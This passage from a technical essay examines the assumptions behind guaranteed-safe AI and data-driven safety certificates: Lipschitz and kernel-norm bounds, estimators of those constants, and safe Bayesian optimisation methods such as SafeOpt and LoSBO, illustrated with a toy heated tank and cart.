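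For the remaining errors, the reply proposes a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. This helps if the disagreement shows up early enough. The tank with a spike at 0.55 goes from a permitted temperature to 1.2 in a single step, so the monitor would detect the error only after the tank had overheated. The reply also describes a design where the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still return the system to safety over the next few steps. A short horizon makes the proof easier and addresses Dickson's complaint about long-term predictions, but the backup must also work in the real world, which requires its own assumptions.

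Dalrymple and colleagues answered a similar objection in their original paper by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to prefer a written assumption to a hidden one, but it doesn't show that the written assumption has enough support to justify a certificate. They also argued that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an agent can succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes along, without any model that is accurate in all the situations a proof would have to cover.

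Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Engineers can measure a cart's braking on dry concrete and find physical reasons why it should not fall below a certain value. Nobody has a comparable list of variables, let alone limits on them, for the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence or of a chatbot's answer on its reader. Dickson's criticism is strong in those cases, but for heaters and vehicles it amounts to a demand for evidence behind each number, which the defenders of guaranteed safe AI have no reason to refuse.

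### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to test these ideas on physical systems but has since changed direction. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, it originally aimed to use AI, under quantitative safety guarantees, in real systems that join software to physical processes. ARIA has dropped a planned second call for such applications, giving the rapid progress of frontier AI as the main reason, but the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help produce proofs about widely used software and hardware.

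Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical adviser. Its director, Nora Ammann, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It has also become less hopeful that countries will soon agree to release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". It is due to finish at the end of 2027. Physical systems remain on the list of later applications, but because the programme is focusing on cybersecurity first, it will probably produce less evidence about models of the physical world than it would have under the original plan.

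The new thesis makes written assumptions even more important. Ammann argues that if AI agents produce most of the proofs and a small program checks them, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People have to audit these carefully, and the programme is funding tools that would reveal hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### When the declared number is a guess

An auditor may find that nobody knows where a number came from. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a verifier only shift the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent their time asking directly what could go wrong.

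Replacing a question about safety with one about an assumption can help if the new question is easier to answer. It is hard to investigate whether the tank is safe between readings, but someone who knows the heater, the relay and the volume of water can investigate whether the slope could exceed 1.4. That work includes asking what could go wrong, which is how a wet floor gets onto the cart's list. For an arbitrary DNA sequence, the new question may be just as hard as the old one, in which case the mathematics adds little except an impression of precision.

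That impression can do harm even with a simple machine. Suppose an engineer first declares that the tank's slope is at most 2, and the procedure does not certify the tank. The engineer tries 1.6, then 1.4, and the procedure certifies it. Every calculation is correct, but the engineer chose the assumption to get the certificate. A manager who reads "certified, L = 1.4" cannot tell whether the limit was chosen this way or based on the heater's design.

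A safety analysis is more useful if it includes the value at which its conclusion changes. For example, it can show that the certificate holds for any slope up to 1.4, without assuming that the real slope is below 1.4. Readers can then compare that limit with separate evidence about the slope. The certificate has a comfortable margin if tests of the heater suggest that the slope stays below 0.8, but nobody should rely on it if the best estimate is between 1 and 2.

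With several assumptions, the turning point for each depends on the others. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the cart keeps its certificate as long as full braking slows it by at least about 1.8 m/s². If the engineers cut the delay to 0.1 seconds, about 1.5 m/s² is enough. A single column of declared values would not show this trade-off, or that the cart can keep its certificate with brakes somewhat weaker than the original 2 m/s².

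Each number also needs a reason that other people can examine. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. The "grounds" column in the cart's list serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. An entry may be "engineering judgment, no test yet" if that is accurate. If the engineer lowered the limit after seeing the first verdict, the entry should include that too.

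## Limits on how sharply the system's response can change

The verdict on the tank has so far depended on a limit on the slope of its response. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant. For a closed loop g, it is a number L such that every pair of states x and x′ satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

The condition leaves the shape of the response open and restricts only how fast it can change.

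### Envelopes around the readings

Suppose an engineer measures yᵢ = g(xᵢ) without noise. Applying the inequality to xᵢ and any other state x shows that g(x) lies within L|x − xᵢ| of yᵢ. On a graph, this is a wedge that opens out from the reading. Every reading has a wedge of its own, and g must stay inside all of them:

maxᵢ (yᵢ − L|x − xᵢ|) ≤ g(x) ≤ minᵢ (yᵢ + L|x − xᵢ|)

The two sides are the lower and upper envelopes. Between neighbouring readings y₁ and y₂, a distance s apart, the upper envelope peaks at (y₁ + y₂)/2 + Ls/2. The tank's upper envelope is highest at 0.55, where it gives the bound 0.93 + 0.05L. This bound is 0.98 for L = 1 and 1.03 for L = 2, and it certifies the tank up to L = 1.4.

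Tightening these bounds requires more data or a stronger assumption. The upper envelope is itself a function with Lipschitz constant L that passes through every reading, so it belongs to the consistent set. When L = 2, a tank that follows this envelope fits the whole record and overheats from 0.55.

In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) prove that such envelopes are the tightest possible, and they allow for noisy readings. "Set membership" means working with the whole set of functions consistent with the readings instead of picking one. If each reading is off by at most ε, the true value at xᵢ lies between yᵢ − ε and yᵢ + ε, so the upper envelope rises by ε and the lower one falls by ε. The tank's bound becomes 0.93 + ε + 0.05L. A thermometer error of up to 0.02 therefore lowers the largest slope that still allows a certificate from 1.4 to 1.

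An engineer who needs a single prediction can take the midpoint between the envelopes, which Milanese and Novara show has the smallest guaranteed error. At 0.55, with L = 1 and no noise, the envelopes are 0.88 and 0.98, so the midpoint is 0.93 and is wrong by at most 0.05. If the declared L is far too large, the nearest reading determines both envelopes, and the midpoint equals that reading. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) is named for this effect, because a k-NN regressor predicts from the nearest recorded points. The prediction may still be accurate, but the gap between the envelopes grows in proportion to L, so an excessive L makes the guaranteed error bound too wide to be useful long before it makes the prediction inaccurate.

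Using a single L for the whole range often makes the envelopes wider than necessary. A cart's next speed rises by nearly 1 m/s for each extra 1 m/s of present speed, and a simple linear model predicts most of that rise. Milanese and Novara suggest subtracting such a model from the data and bounding only the slope of the remainder. If that slope is at most 0.1, the envelopes are about ten times narrower than with L = 1. They also rescale the input variables so that a steep response in one direction does not loosen the bound in the others.

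### A certificate for conditions at every state

The same reasoning extends to any condition that must hold at every state. Samari and colleagues combine the conditions on a certificate into one function h(x, d), where d lists the certificate's adjustable coefficients. The certificate is valid if h(x, d) ≤ 0 at every state. The analyst can evaluate h only at sampled states, because it depends on the unknown system, and so looks for the coefficients that make the largest sampled value of h as low as possible. Call this lowest value μ\*. The covering radius ρ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample. If L is a Lipschitz constant of h, the certificate is valid everywhere when

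μ\* + Lρ ≤ 0

The proof starts from the fact that every state x has a sample xᵢ within ρ of it. Therefore, h(x) ≤ h(xᵢ) + Lρ ≤ μ\* + Lρ ≤ 0.

The tank's certificate B(x) = x − 1 has no coefficients to choose, and h(x) = g(x) − 1. The largest sampled value of h is −0.07 and the covering radius is 0.05, which again gives L ≤ 1.4. The envelopes are generally a little sharper because they use each reading's own value, whereas this test uses the largest sampled value everywhere. The two methods agree for the tank because its highest readings are next to each other.

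The L in this test describes h, not the machine. If B has Lipschitz constant L_B and the closed loop g has L_g, then B(g(x)) has a constant of at most L_B × L_g, so a steep certificate needs more closely spaced samples. Multiplying B by ten doesn't help, because it changes the tank's μ\* from −0.07 to −0.7 but also makes L ten times larger.

The analyst can check the inequality only after solving the sampled problem, so nobody knows beforehand how many samples will be enough. If the check fails, the analyst can add samples to shrink ρ and try again. Samari and colleagues give a similar test for randomly drawn samples, whose result holds with a stated confidence.

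### How many readings this takes

The samples have to cover the whole state space. If an engineer divides each dimension into ten cells and takes one reading per cell, the tank needs 10 readings, a system with two state variables needs 100, and one with n variables needs 10ⁿ. A drone has twelve state variables, which describe its position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates, so it needs a trillion readings. At one reading a second, that would take about 32,000 years. If the controller is not yet fixed, the inputs add more dimensions.

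Keeping the same accuracy in higher dimensions takes more than 10ⁿ samples, because the corners of a cell are farther from its centre. With cells 0.1 wide, the distance from centre to corner, called the covering radius, is 0.05√n. This is 0.05 for the tank and 0.17 for the drone, so the same L would use up more than three times as much of the drone's safety margin.

These methods also require someone to put the machine into each chosen state and let it run for one step. Samari and colleagues therefore consider them suited mainly to simulators, but using a simulator adds an assumption about how much it differs from the machine.

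Choosing readings adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed. For L = 2, the tank's upper envelope exceeds 1 in only four of the ten gaps, between 0.4 and 0.8. One extra reading in the middle of each of these four gaps is enough to certify the tank, provided the new readings fall close to the straight lines between the old ones. This takes fifteen readings in total, whereas halving every gap would take twenty-one.

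Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz calculate the cost of a closely related task, which is to find a function's maximum and certify that the answer is accurate to within δ. Under a weak assumption about the domain, the smallest possible number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + δ)ⁿ

States where f is far below its maximum add little to the integral, so they need few readings. But the exponent n remains, so for a machine that operates close to its limit over much of its range, the number of readings needed still grows exponentially with the dimension.

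### Errors over many steps

L also controls how fast prediction errors grow. Suppose a model's one-step prediction is wrong by at most e at every state, and an engineer feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. After t steps the predicted and true states differ by some amount Eₜ. The next prediction has two sources of error. The model adds up to e of its own, and the true system would turn a difference of Eₜ between two states into a difference of up to L × Eₜ. So

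Eₜ₊₁ ≤ e + L Eₜ

If the prediction starts from the true state, then after T steps the error is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹), which for L ≠ 1 equals

e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

With e = 0.01 and T = 20, the bound is about 0.09 for L = 0.9 and about 1.87 for L = 1.2. When L is below 1, differences shrink at every step and the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with T. A bound of 1.87 is useless for the tank, whose safe range is only 1 wide.

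This is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. But a good one-step fit does not rule out a large error. Milanese and Novara warn in *Model Quality in Identification of Nonlinear Systems* that standard methods, which minimise the one-step error, don't necessarily give a small error when the model simulates future behavior, and that this error may be unbounded.

A safety proof can avoid the problem, because a barrier certificate needs only one-step bounds. For L = 1.4, the bound on the tank's 20-step prediction error is about 21, so it gives almost no information about where in the safe range the tank's state will be. A barrier certificate can still prove that the state never leaves that range, because no single step from inside the range leads out of it.

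### Why the readings bound L only from below

By definition, the slope between any two points is at most L. The steepest slope in the tank's eleven readings is 0.5, so they show only that L is at least 0.5. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input, because L is a maximum over the whole range of inputs.

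Noise weakens even the lower bound. If each reading can be off by up to ε, the difference between two readings can be off by up to 2ε. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) subtracts 2ε from the difference before dividing by the distance, and proves that the resulting slopes never exceed the true constant. With a thermometer error of 0.02, the tank's largest corrected slope is 0.4, from the readings at 0 and 0.4.

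An upper bound has to come from something other than the readings, such as the physics of the tank. Suppose the heater holds its power constant during each step, full power warms the tank by 0.8, and a change of one unit in temperature changes the controller's power command by no more than its full range. At a fixed power, two tanks that start at different temperatures drift closer together, so this part of the response has a slope between 0 and 1. The controller contributes a slope between −0.8 and 0.8. Adding the largest magnitudes gives L = 1.8, which is too large for a certificate. But if the controller never raises the power as the tank warms, its slope cannot be positive, and the total slope lies between −0.8 and 1. L = 1 is then enough, and the analysis certifies the tank. A relay that sticks would invalidate this argument, so the engineer should test the relay before relying on the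 certificate.

### Estimators and what each one assumes

When engineers can't derive L from physical reasoning, they often estimate it from data. *Iterative data-driven inference of nonlinearity measures via successive graph approximation* (2020), which builds the same kind of envelope, states that L is generally not known beforehand and mentions several estimators. Strongin's estimator, one of the simplest, multiplies the largest observed slope by a safety factor. For the tank, a factor of two gives L = 1 and a certificate, while a factor of three gives L = 1.5 and no certificate, and the readings provide no basis for choosing between them.

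Milanese and Novara first fit a rough model, such as a neural network, and take its steepest slope as a reasonable value for L. They also calculate the smallest L consistent with the data for each possible noise bound, and choose a value above it. One of their test cases is a real water heater, with 3,000 readings of temperature and voltage taken three seconds apart. The method's weakness is that a fitted model tends to be smooth where it has no data, so its steepest slope would not reflect a spike like the one at 0.55.

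Wood and Zhang's 1996 method estimates L using the statistics of extremes. As *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes it, the analyst draws a batch of pairs of data points, records the steepest slope in the batch, and repeats this many times. The analyst then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve with a hard upper end, to the recorded slopes. That upper end is the estimate of L. The method assumes that the steepest slopes follow this distribution, so that the sampled slopes indicate how much steeper the response can get. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) uses this estimator and notes that it converges to the true value only as the amount of data grows without limit. In the tank's record no pair has a slope above 0.5, however many batches the analyst draws, so the fit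 extrapolates from data that may miss the steepest part of the response.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, estimate the Lipschitz constant without choosing a distribution in advance. They compute the slopes between all pairs of data points and smooth them into a density curve. Their estimate is the largest slope at which this curve is still above a small threshold. Smoothing spreads the curve slightly past the largest observed slope, so the estimate tends to be high. In tests on five functions of one variable, every estimate made with at least 100 points and a threshold of 0.01 or less was too high, which is safer than too low. For one function with a true constant of 8.378, the average estimate was 8.97 from 100 points and 8.51 from 500.

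The theory behind the method guarantees less than these results suggest. Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the samples surround the region where the response is steepest, that the response is twice differentiable, and that the samples are uniformly random. Under these assumptions they prove that, with high probability, some observed slope comes close to L from below, but not that the final estimate exceeds L. This matters because they show that a controller designed with too large an L keeps its guarantee, while one designed with too small an L may lose it. The proof also needs many samples. Coming within about 10% of L takes roughly 100 times as many for each extra dimension, apart from a constant that depends on the dimension.

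*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) chooses its estimate of the Lipschitz constant L from a fixed grid of candidate values. After finitely many independent, uniformly random samples, the estimate becomes a valid Lipschitz constant for the function. This guarantee is stronger than approaching L in the limit, but an engineer who does not know L cannot tell whether enough samples have been taken.

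Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, estimate the Lipschitz constant L with least-squares regression. Their method is faster than earlier ones with comparable convergence guarantees, and it requires little or no prior knowledge of the function or the noise distribution. The estimate converges to L as the data grow. The method therefore suits optimisation, where a poor early estimate may only waste some evaluations, but convergence alone cannot justify a safety certificate based on the data collected so far.

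Some guarantees about L only limit how often slopes steeper than the estimate occur. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) handles bounded noise in both the inputs and the outputs, and assumes that the samples come from a fixed distribution. With at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, it guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that its estimate is wrong for less than a fraction ε of that distribution. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes 691 samples. Suppose the tank's response has a spike one thousandth of the range wide. Only pairs with at least one point in the spike can reveal it, and these make up about 0.2% of all random pairs. An estimate that ignores the spike could therefore meet the 1% guarantee even though the true L is much larger.

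Keslin's method applies to normally distributed noise whose variance stays within fixed limits, and to test points drawn independently. It gives a lower confidence bound on L, which L exceeds with probability at least 1 − α, and Keslin proves that the bound converges to L. He suggests that choosing a large α can make the bound overestimate L more often, so that it can be treated, in some sense, as an upper bound. This doesn't work for a safety analysis, because the guarantee caps the probability of an overestimate at α but sets no minimum for it. Even with a large α, the bound may fall below L almost every time.

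*On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* replaces the single L with a separate constant for each data point, estimated from the neighbours within a set distance. This tightens the bounds where the response changes slowly, but makes a hidden spike harder to guard against. For the tank, with neighbours up to 0.1 away, the steepest slope is 0.3 around the reading at 0.5 and 0.2 around the reading at 0.6. The method would therefore give a lower limit on both sides of the spike than the overall limit of 0.5.

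An estimated L can still be a sensible choice if the engineer has reason to believe that the samples include the steepest part of the response. That belief then belongs on the list of inputs along with the estimate.

### Jumps and contact

Some systems have no finite L. If the response jumps by J between two states a distance s apart, the slope is J/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. Relays, gear changes and contact can cause such jumps. For example, suppose a ball is falling at 2 m/s towards a hard floor and is recorded every 0.01 seconds. If it is 21 mm above the floor at one reading, it is still falling at the next, but from 19 mm it has already bounced and may be rising at 1.6 m/s. The 2 mm difference in height has become a difference of about 3.6 m/s in velocity, and the heights could be much closer together with the same result.

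An estimator still returns a number for a system whose response jumps, because every finite data set has a steepest slope. The warning sign is that this slope roughly doubles each time the engineer halves the spacing between data points near the jump. Chakrabarty and colleagues list friction and contact among the effects that make accurate models hard to obtain, but their theorem requires a twice-differentiable response, which rules out jumps.

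One remedy is to treat a jump as noise. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) allows the response to be the sum of a Lipschitz function and a discontinuous but bounded one, and counts the second part towards the noise bound. For the tank, a possible jump of height J at an unknown temperature raises the bound to 0.93 + J + 0.05L. If the jump is 0.04, a certificate is possible only for a slope of at most 0.6, and if the jump is more than 0.07, no certificate is possible. The engineer also has to know how large the jump can be, and the readings show this only if they fall on both sides of it.

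If the engineer knows where the jump happens, treating each side separately avoids this penalty, because each reading then limits the response only on its own side. With a switch at 0.55, every temperature in that gap is still within 0.05 of a reading on its own side, so the tank keeps its certificate for slopes up to 1.4. With a switch at 0.59, temperatures just below it are 0.09 from the reading at 0.5, and the largest allowed slope falls to about 0.78. Milanese and Novara consider a similar division into regions with different slope limits, and note that finding suitable regions may not be easy. For a legged robot, the boundaries depend on which foot is touching the ground and on the shape of the terrain.

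Even a hard floor gives way slightly, so a physical system's response may never truly jump. L is then finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. If the tank's response can rise by 0.3 within a thousandth of the range, L is at least 300, and a grid fine enough to certify the tank needs more than 2,000 readings. With three state variables and the same spacing, the grid would need nearly ten billion.

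## Limits on complexity measured by a kernel

A limit on slope allows the tank's curve to zigzag at full steepness across its whole range. An engineer who expects a smoother response can limit the curve's overall complexity instead. Kernel methods measure this complexity with a single number, the kernel norm. These methods are popular for tuning robots and other machines because they put error bars around each prediction and help choose the next experiment. A limit on the kernel norm can turn those error bars into guaranteed bounds, but such a limit is much harder to justify than a limit on slope.

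### Kernels and the kernel norm

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that expresses how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The kernel equals 1 when its two inputs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 0.1, it is about 0.61 for temperatures 0.1 apart and 0.01 for temperatures 0.3 apart.

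With one input fixed at xᵢ, the kernel is a bump centred on xᵢ. Adding bumps of different heights αᵢ produces more complicated curves:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

The kernel norm of such a curve, which the literature calls the RKHS norm (for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"), is the square root of

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A curve that turns sharply within one length scale needs large bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, and these make the norm large. The definition extends to limits of sums of bumps, and any other function counts as having an infinite norm.

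The norm is easier to picture for the exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|). On the tank's range from 0 to 1 it is given by

‖f‖² = ½[f(0)² + f(1)²] + ½∫₀¹ [f(x)² + f′(x)²] dx

where f′ is the slope. The tank's straight-line curve has a norm of about 1.03, and the curve with the spike at 0.55 has a norm of about 1.59. A Lipschitz constant limits the slope at every point, but this norm adds up squared slopes over the whole range. It therefore tolerates a very steep stretch if the stretch is short enough.

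To use a limit B on the norm, suppose that the readings are free of noise, and let s be the curve of smallest norm that passes through all of them. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the bound

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²)

P(x) depends only on the kernel and the positions of the readings. It is zero at each reading and grows with distance from the readings. The square root measures how much complexity remains after the curve fits the data. For the tank with the exponential kernel, ‖s‖ is about 1.03, and at 0.55, s = 0.929 and P = 0.224. The upper bound there stays within the limit of 1 if B is at most 1.08. With 101 readings close to the same straight lines, B could be as large as 1.43.

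The slope limit of 1 that certified the tank earlier gives a B too large for a certificate. That limit also keeps the next temperature below 0.98, and putting both numbers into the integral gives B = 1.27. Deriving B from a slope limit is harder still for smoother kernels, because their norms also count second and higher derivatives. The squared exponential kernel gives an infinite norm to any curve with a corner, including the straight-line curve. Converting a norm bound into a slope limit is simple, because with this kernel a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ.

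### Gaussian processes and their error bars

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal random variables, with the kernel as their covariance, so nearby inputs probably have similar outputs. Gaussian process regression updates this distribution with the readings. If the average before any readings is zero, the updated mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) are

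μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here y is the vector of readings, K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of recorded inputs, and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each recorded input. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance the user enters. The mean is the prediction, and people usually draw error bars of two or three standard deviations σ around it.

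The readings y appear in the formula for μ but not in the one for σ², so once the user has fixed the kernel and λ, the error bars depend on where the readings were taken but not on their values. The error bars also depend heavily on the kernel. With noise-free readings, σ at 0.55 is 0.22 for the exponential kernel above but less than 0.02 for a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.3. Under the second kernel, a spike to 1.2 would be more than ten standard deviations from the mean, although no reading rules it out.

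Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain why these error bars are not a guarantee. The probabilities describe a curve drawn at random from the Gaussian process, but a real tank has one fixed curve, and only the noise changes when an engineer repeats the experiment. If that curve has a spike that leaves the error bars, it may do so in every repetition. A safety analysis also needs the error bars to hold at every input, whereas their probabilities apply to one input at a time. Even if the Gaussian process were the right distribution, an error bar of two standard deviations would contain the true value at a given input about 95% of the time, and the chance of this happening at all of 100 independent inputs would be under 1%.

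### A bound for a fixed curve

A guarantee for a fixed curve has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

with

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

This inequality holds for every input x and every number of readings, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise. The user chooses λ and the acceptable probability of failure, δ. The determinant (det) is computed from the data and grows as readings accumulate, but only slowly when new inputs are close to old ones.

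B and R are declared assumptions. B is an upper limit on ‖f‖ for the kernel in use. R limits the noise, whose extreme values must be, roughly, no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size meets this condition. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from results in a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. Earlier bounds used the maximum information gain, which is difficult to calculate and makes the bounds wider.

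For example, if B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and the kernel equals 1 when its two inputs are the same, then β is about 13.7 after one reading. Most of this comes from B, and more data cannot bring β below B. More readings help by shrinking σ.

### SafeOpt

Engineers often tune a finished controller on the real machine, where a bad setting could cause damage. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) describes this task as optimising a black-box function through noisy evaluations. The input x is now a controller setting, and f(x) is a score for how well the machine performs with it. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. For the tank, the setting could be the controller's gain, which determines how strongly it reacts to temperature, and the score could be how far the highest temperature in a test run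 stays below the limit.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the best setting without trying an unsafe one. This kind of search is called safe Bayesian optimisation. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe, the threshold h, and a Lipschitz constant L for the score.
2. The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the score at every setting, from μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x). If earlier bounds were tighter, it keeps those.
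3. It expands the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some safe setting x has a lower bound of at least h + L|x − x′|.
4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that could still be the best, and those where a good result could make further settings safe.
5. From these candidates it tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds, adds the result to the data, and returns to step 2.

Suppose a gain is safe if its score is at least 0, a gain of 1 scores at least 0.06, and the score changes by at most 0.2 per unit of gain. Then all gains within 0.3 of 1 are safe to try.

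If B, R and L are valid, SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings with probability at least 1 − δ. An error in the bounds can have lasting effects, because the algorithm never widens a bound or removes a setting from the safe set. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe setting could harm a patient.

### What happens when β is a guess

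As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants replaced β with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical values were often so large that the algorithm could not explore, and B was unknown. The guarantee does not apply to a guessed β. Several projects reported good results with these constants, but an engineer cannot safely find the right one by trial and error, because a failed trial is the accident SafeOpt is meant to prevent.

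Fiedler and colleagues tested the guess β = 2 under favourable conditions, giving the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel, and for each function they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings each. On average, the function went outside the error bars at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate must have been far higher for some functions than for others.

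A function can leave its error bars without causing an accident, so the experiments also included 10,000 runs of SafeOpt itself on one such function. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 runs. Real-β-SafeOpt, a version that calculates β from the formula, tried none in 10,000 runs with δ = 0.01 and B set to the true norm of 10. When B was wrongly set to 2.5, it tried at least one unsafe input in 1,338 runs, although δ allows only about 100 such runs.

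A table in the preprint summarises results for 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs on each. The last row covers LoSBO, an alternative algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
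| B = 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Performance is the score of the setting the algorithm finally selects as best, scaled so that the threshold h is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 match the rates for the worst function. The average rates are much lower, and with B = 2.5 the average is below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and an engineer has only one machine, which may resemble the worst function.

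Overestimating B is safe, but it makes the algorithm more likely to fail to start exploring. Real-β-SafeOpt failed to start in 30% of runs when B was set to the true norm and in 68% when B was twice the true norm. An engineer who doesn't know the norm therefore cannot simply set B to a huge number.

### Resting safety on a slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical limit on the kernel norm from realistic knowledge of a non-trivial system. Their alternative, LoSBO (short for "Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization"), keeps the Gaussian process but stops using it to decide what is safe. Suppose a trial at setting xₜ gave the score yₜ, and the noise is never larger than E. LoSBO adds a setting x to the safe set if

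yₜ − E − L|x − xₜ| ≥ h

The left side is the lower envelope around a noisy reading, as in the previous section, so the true score at x is at least h. If the starting settings are safe and L and E are valid, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, whatever the kernel or β. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so the user can tune β freely.

In the main comparison, Fiedler and colleagues used noise between −0.01 and 0.01 and gave each algorithm 20 trials per run. LoSBO performed better than Real-β-SafeOpt even though the latter had the true norm. They suggest this is because LoSBO explores with an optimistic β = 2, which would be unsafe in SafeOpt. When they set the length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs, whereas LoSBO's safety rule does not use the length scale.

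LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the experiments, but this is limited evidence of safety in practice, because the proof already guarantees safety whenever L and E are valid. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which no engineer can do with an unknown machine. The experiments therefore measure performance, but not how often people would specify a valid L. LoSBO also needs a strict noise bound, E, which normally distributed noise does not have, and no theorem guarantees that it finds the best setting.

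Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise bound are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Their objection is fair if both numbers have to come from data, but people can sometimes derive a slope from physics, as with the tank's heater. SafeOpt already requires L, so compared with SafeOpt, LoSBO removes the need for B but requires a stricter noise assumption.

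Both algorithms compare settings on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues' variant, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps LoSBO's safety rule but searches the safe region without a grid.

### Estimating the norm from data

Finite data give only a lower limit on the kernel norm, just as they do for the Lipschitz constant. The curve s has the smallest norm of all curves through the readings, so the true norm is at least ‖s‖. For the tank with the exponential kernel, this lower limit is 1.03, and a certificate requires the true norm to be at most 1.08.

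Tokmak and colleagues generate random curves to find an upper limit on the norm, B, that probably holds. After each trial, their algorithm builds 1,000 curves from randomly placed bumps of random height and adjusts them to fit the data so far. It discards a calculated number of the curves with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network also estimates the norm and can raise B, but the guarantee does not depend on the network. With their settings, the algorithm discards nearly 80 curves, and with 99% confidence the resulting B is high enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with δ = 0.01, this guarantees safety over the whole search with a probability of only about 89%, which is low for a machine that could injure someone.

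The guarantee also assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random curves are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts them essentially in the Bayesian setting, where the unknown function is itself random. They defend the assumption by noting that declaring a B also restricts the possible functions, and that their restriction can adapt as data arrive. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. But these functions were themselves sums of randomly placed bumps, so the test gives little information about other kinds of functions.

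The algorithm improved controllers in six simulated tasks without an unsafe trial, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm repeatedly crashed a simulated lunar lander. The algorithm also tuned two parameters of a real balancing pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

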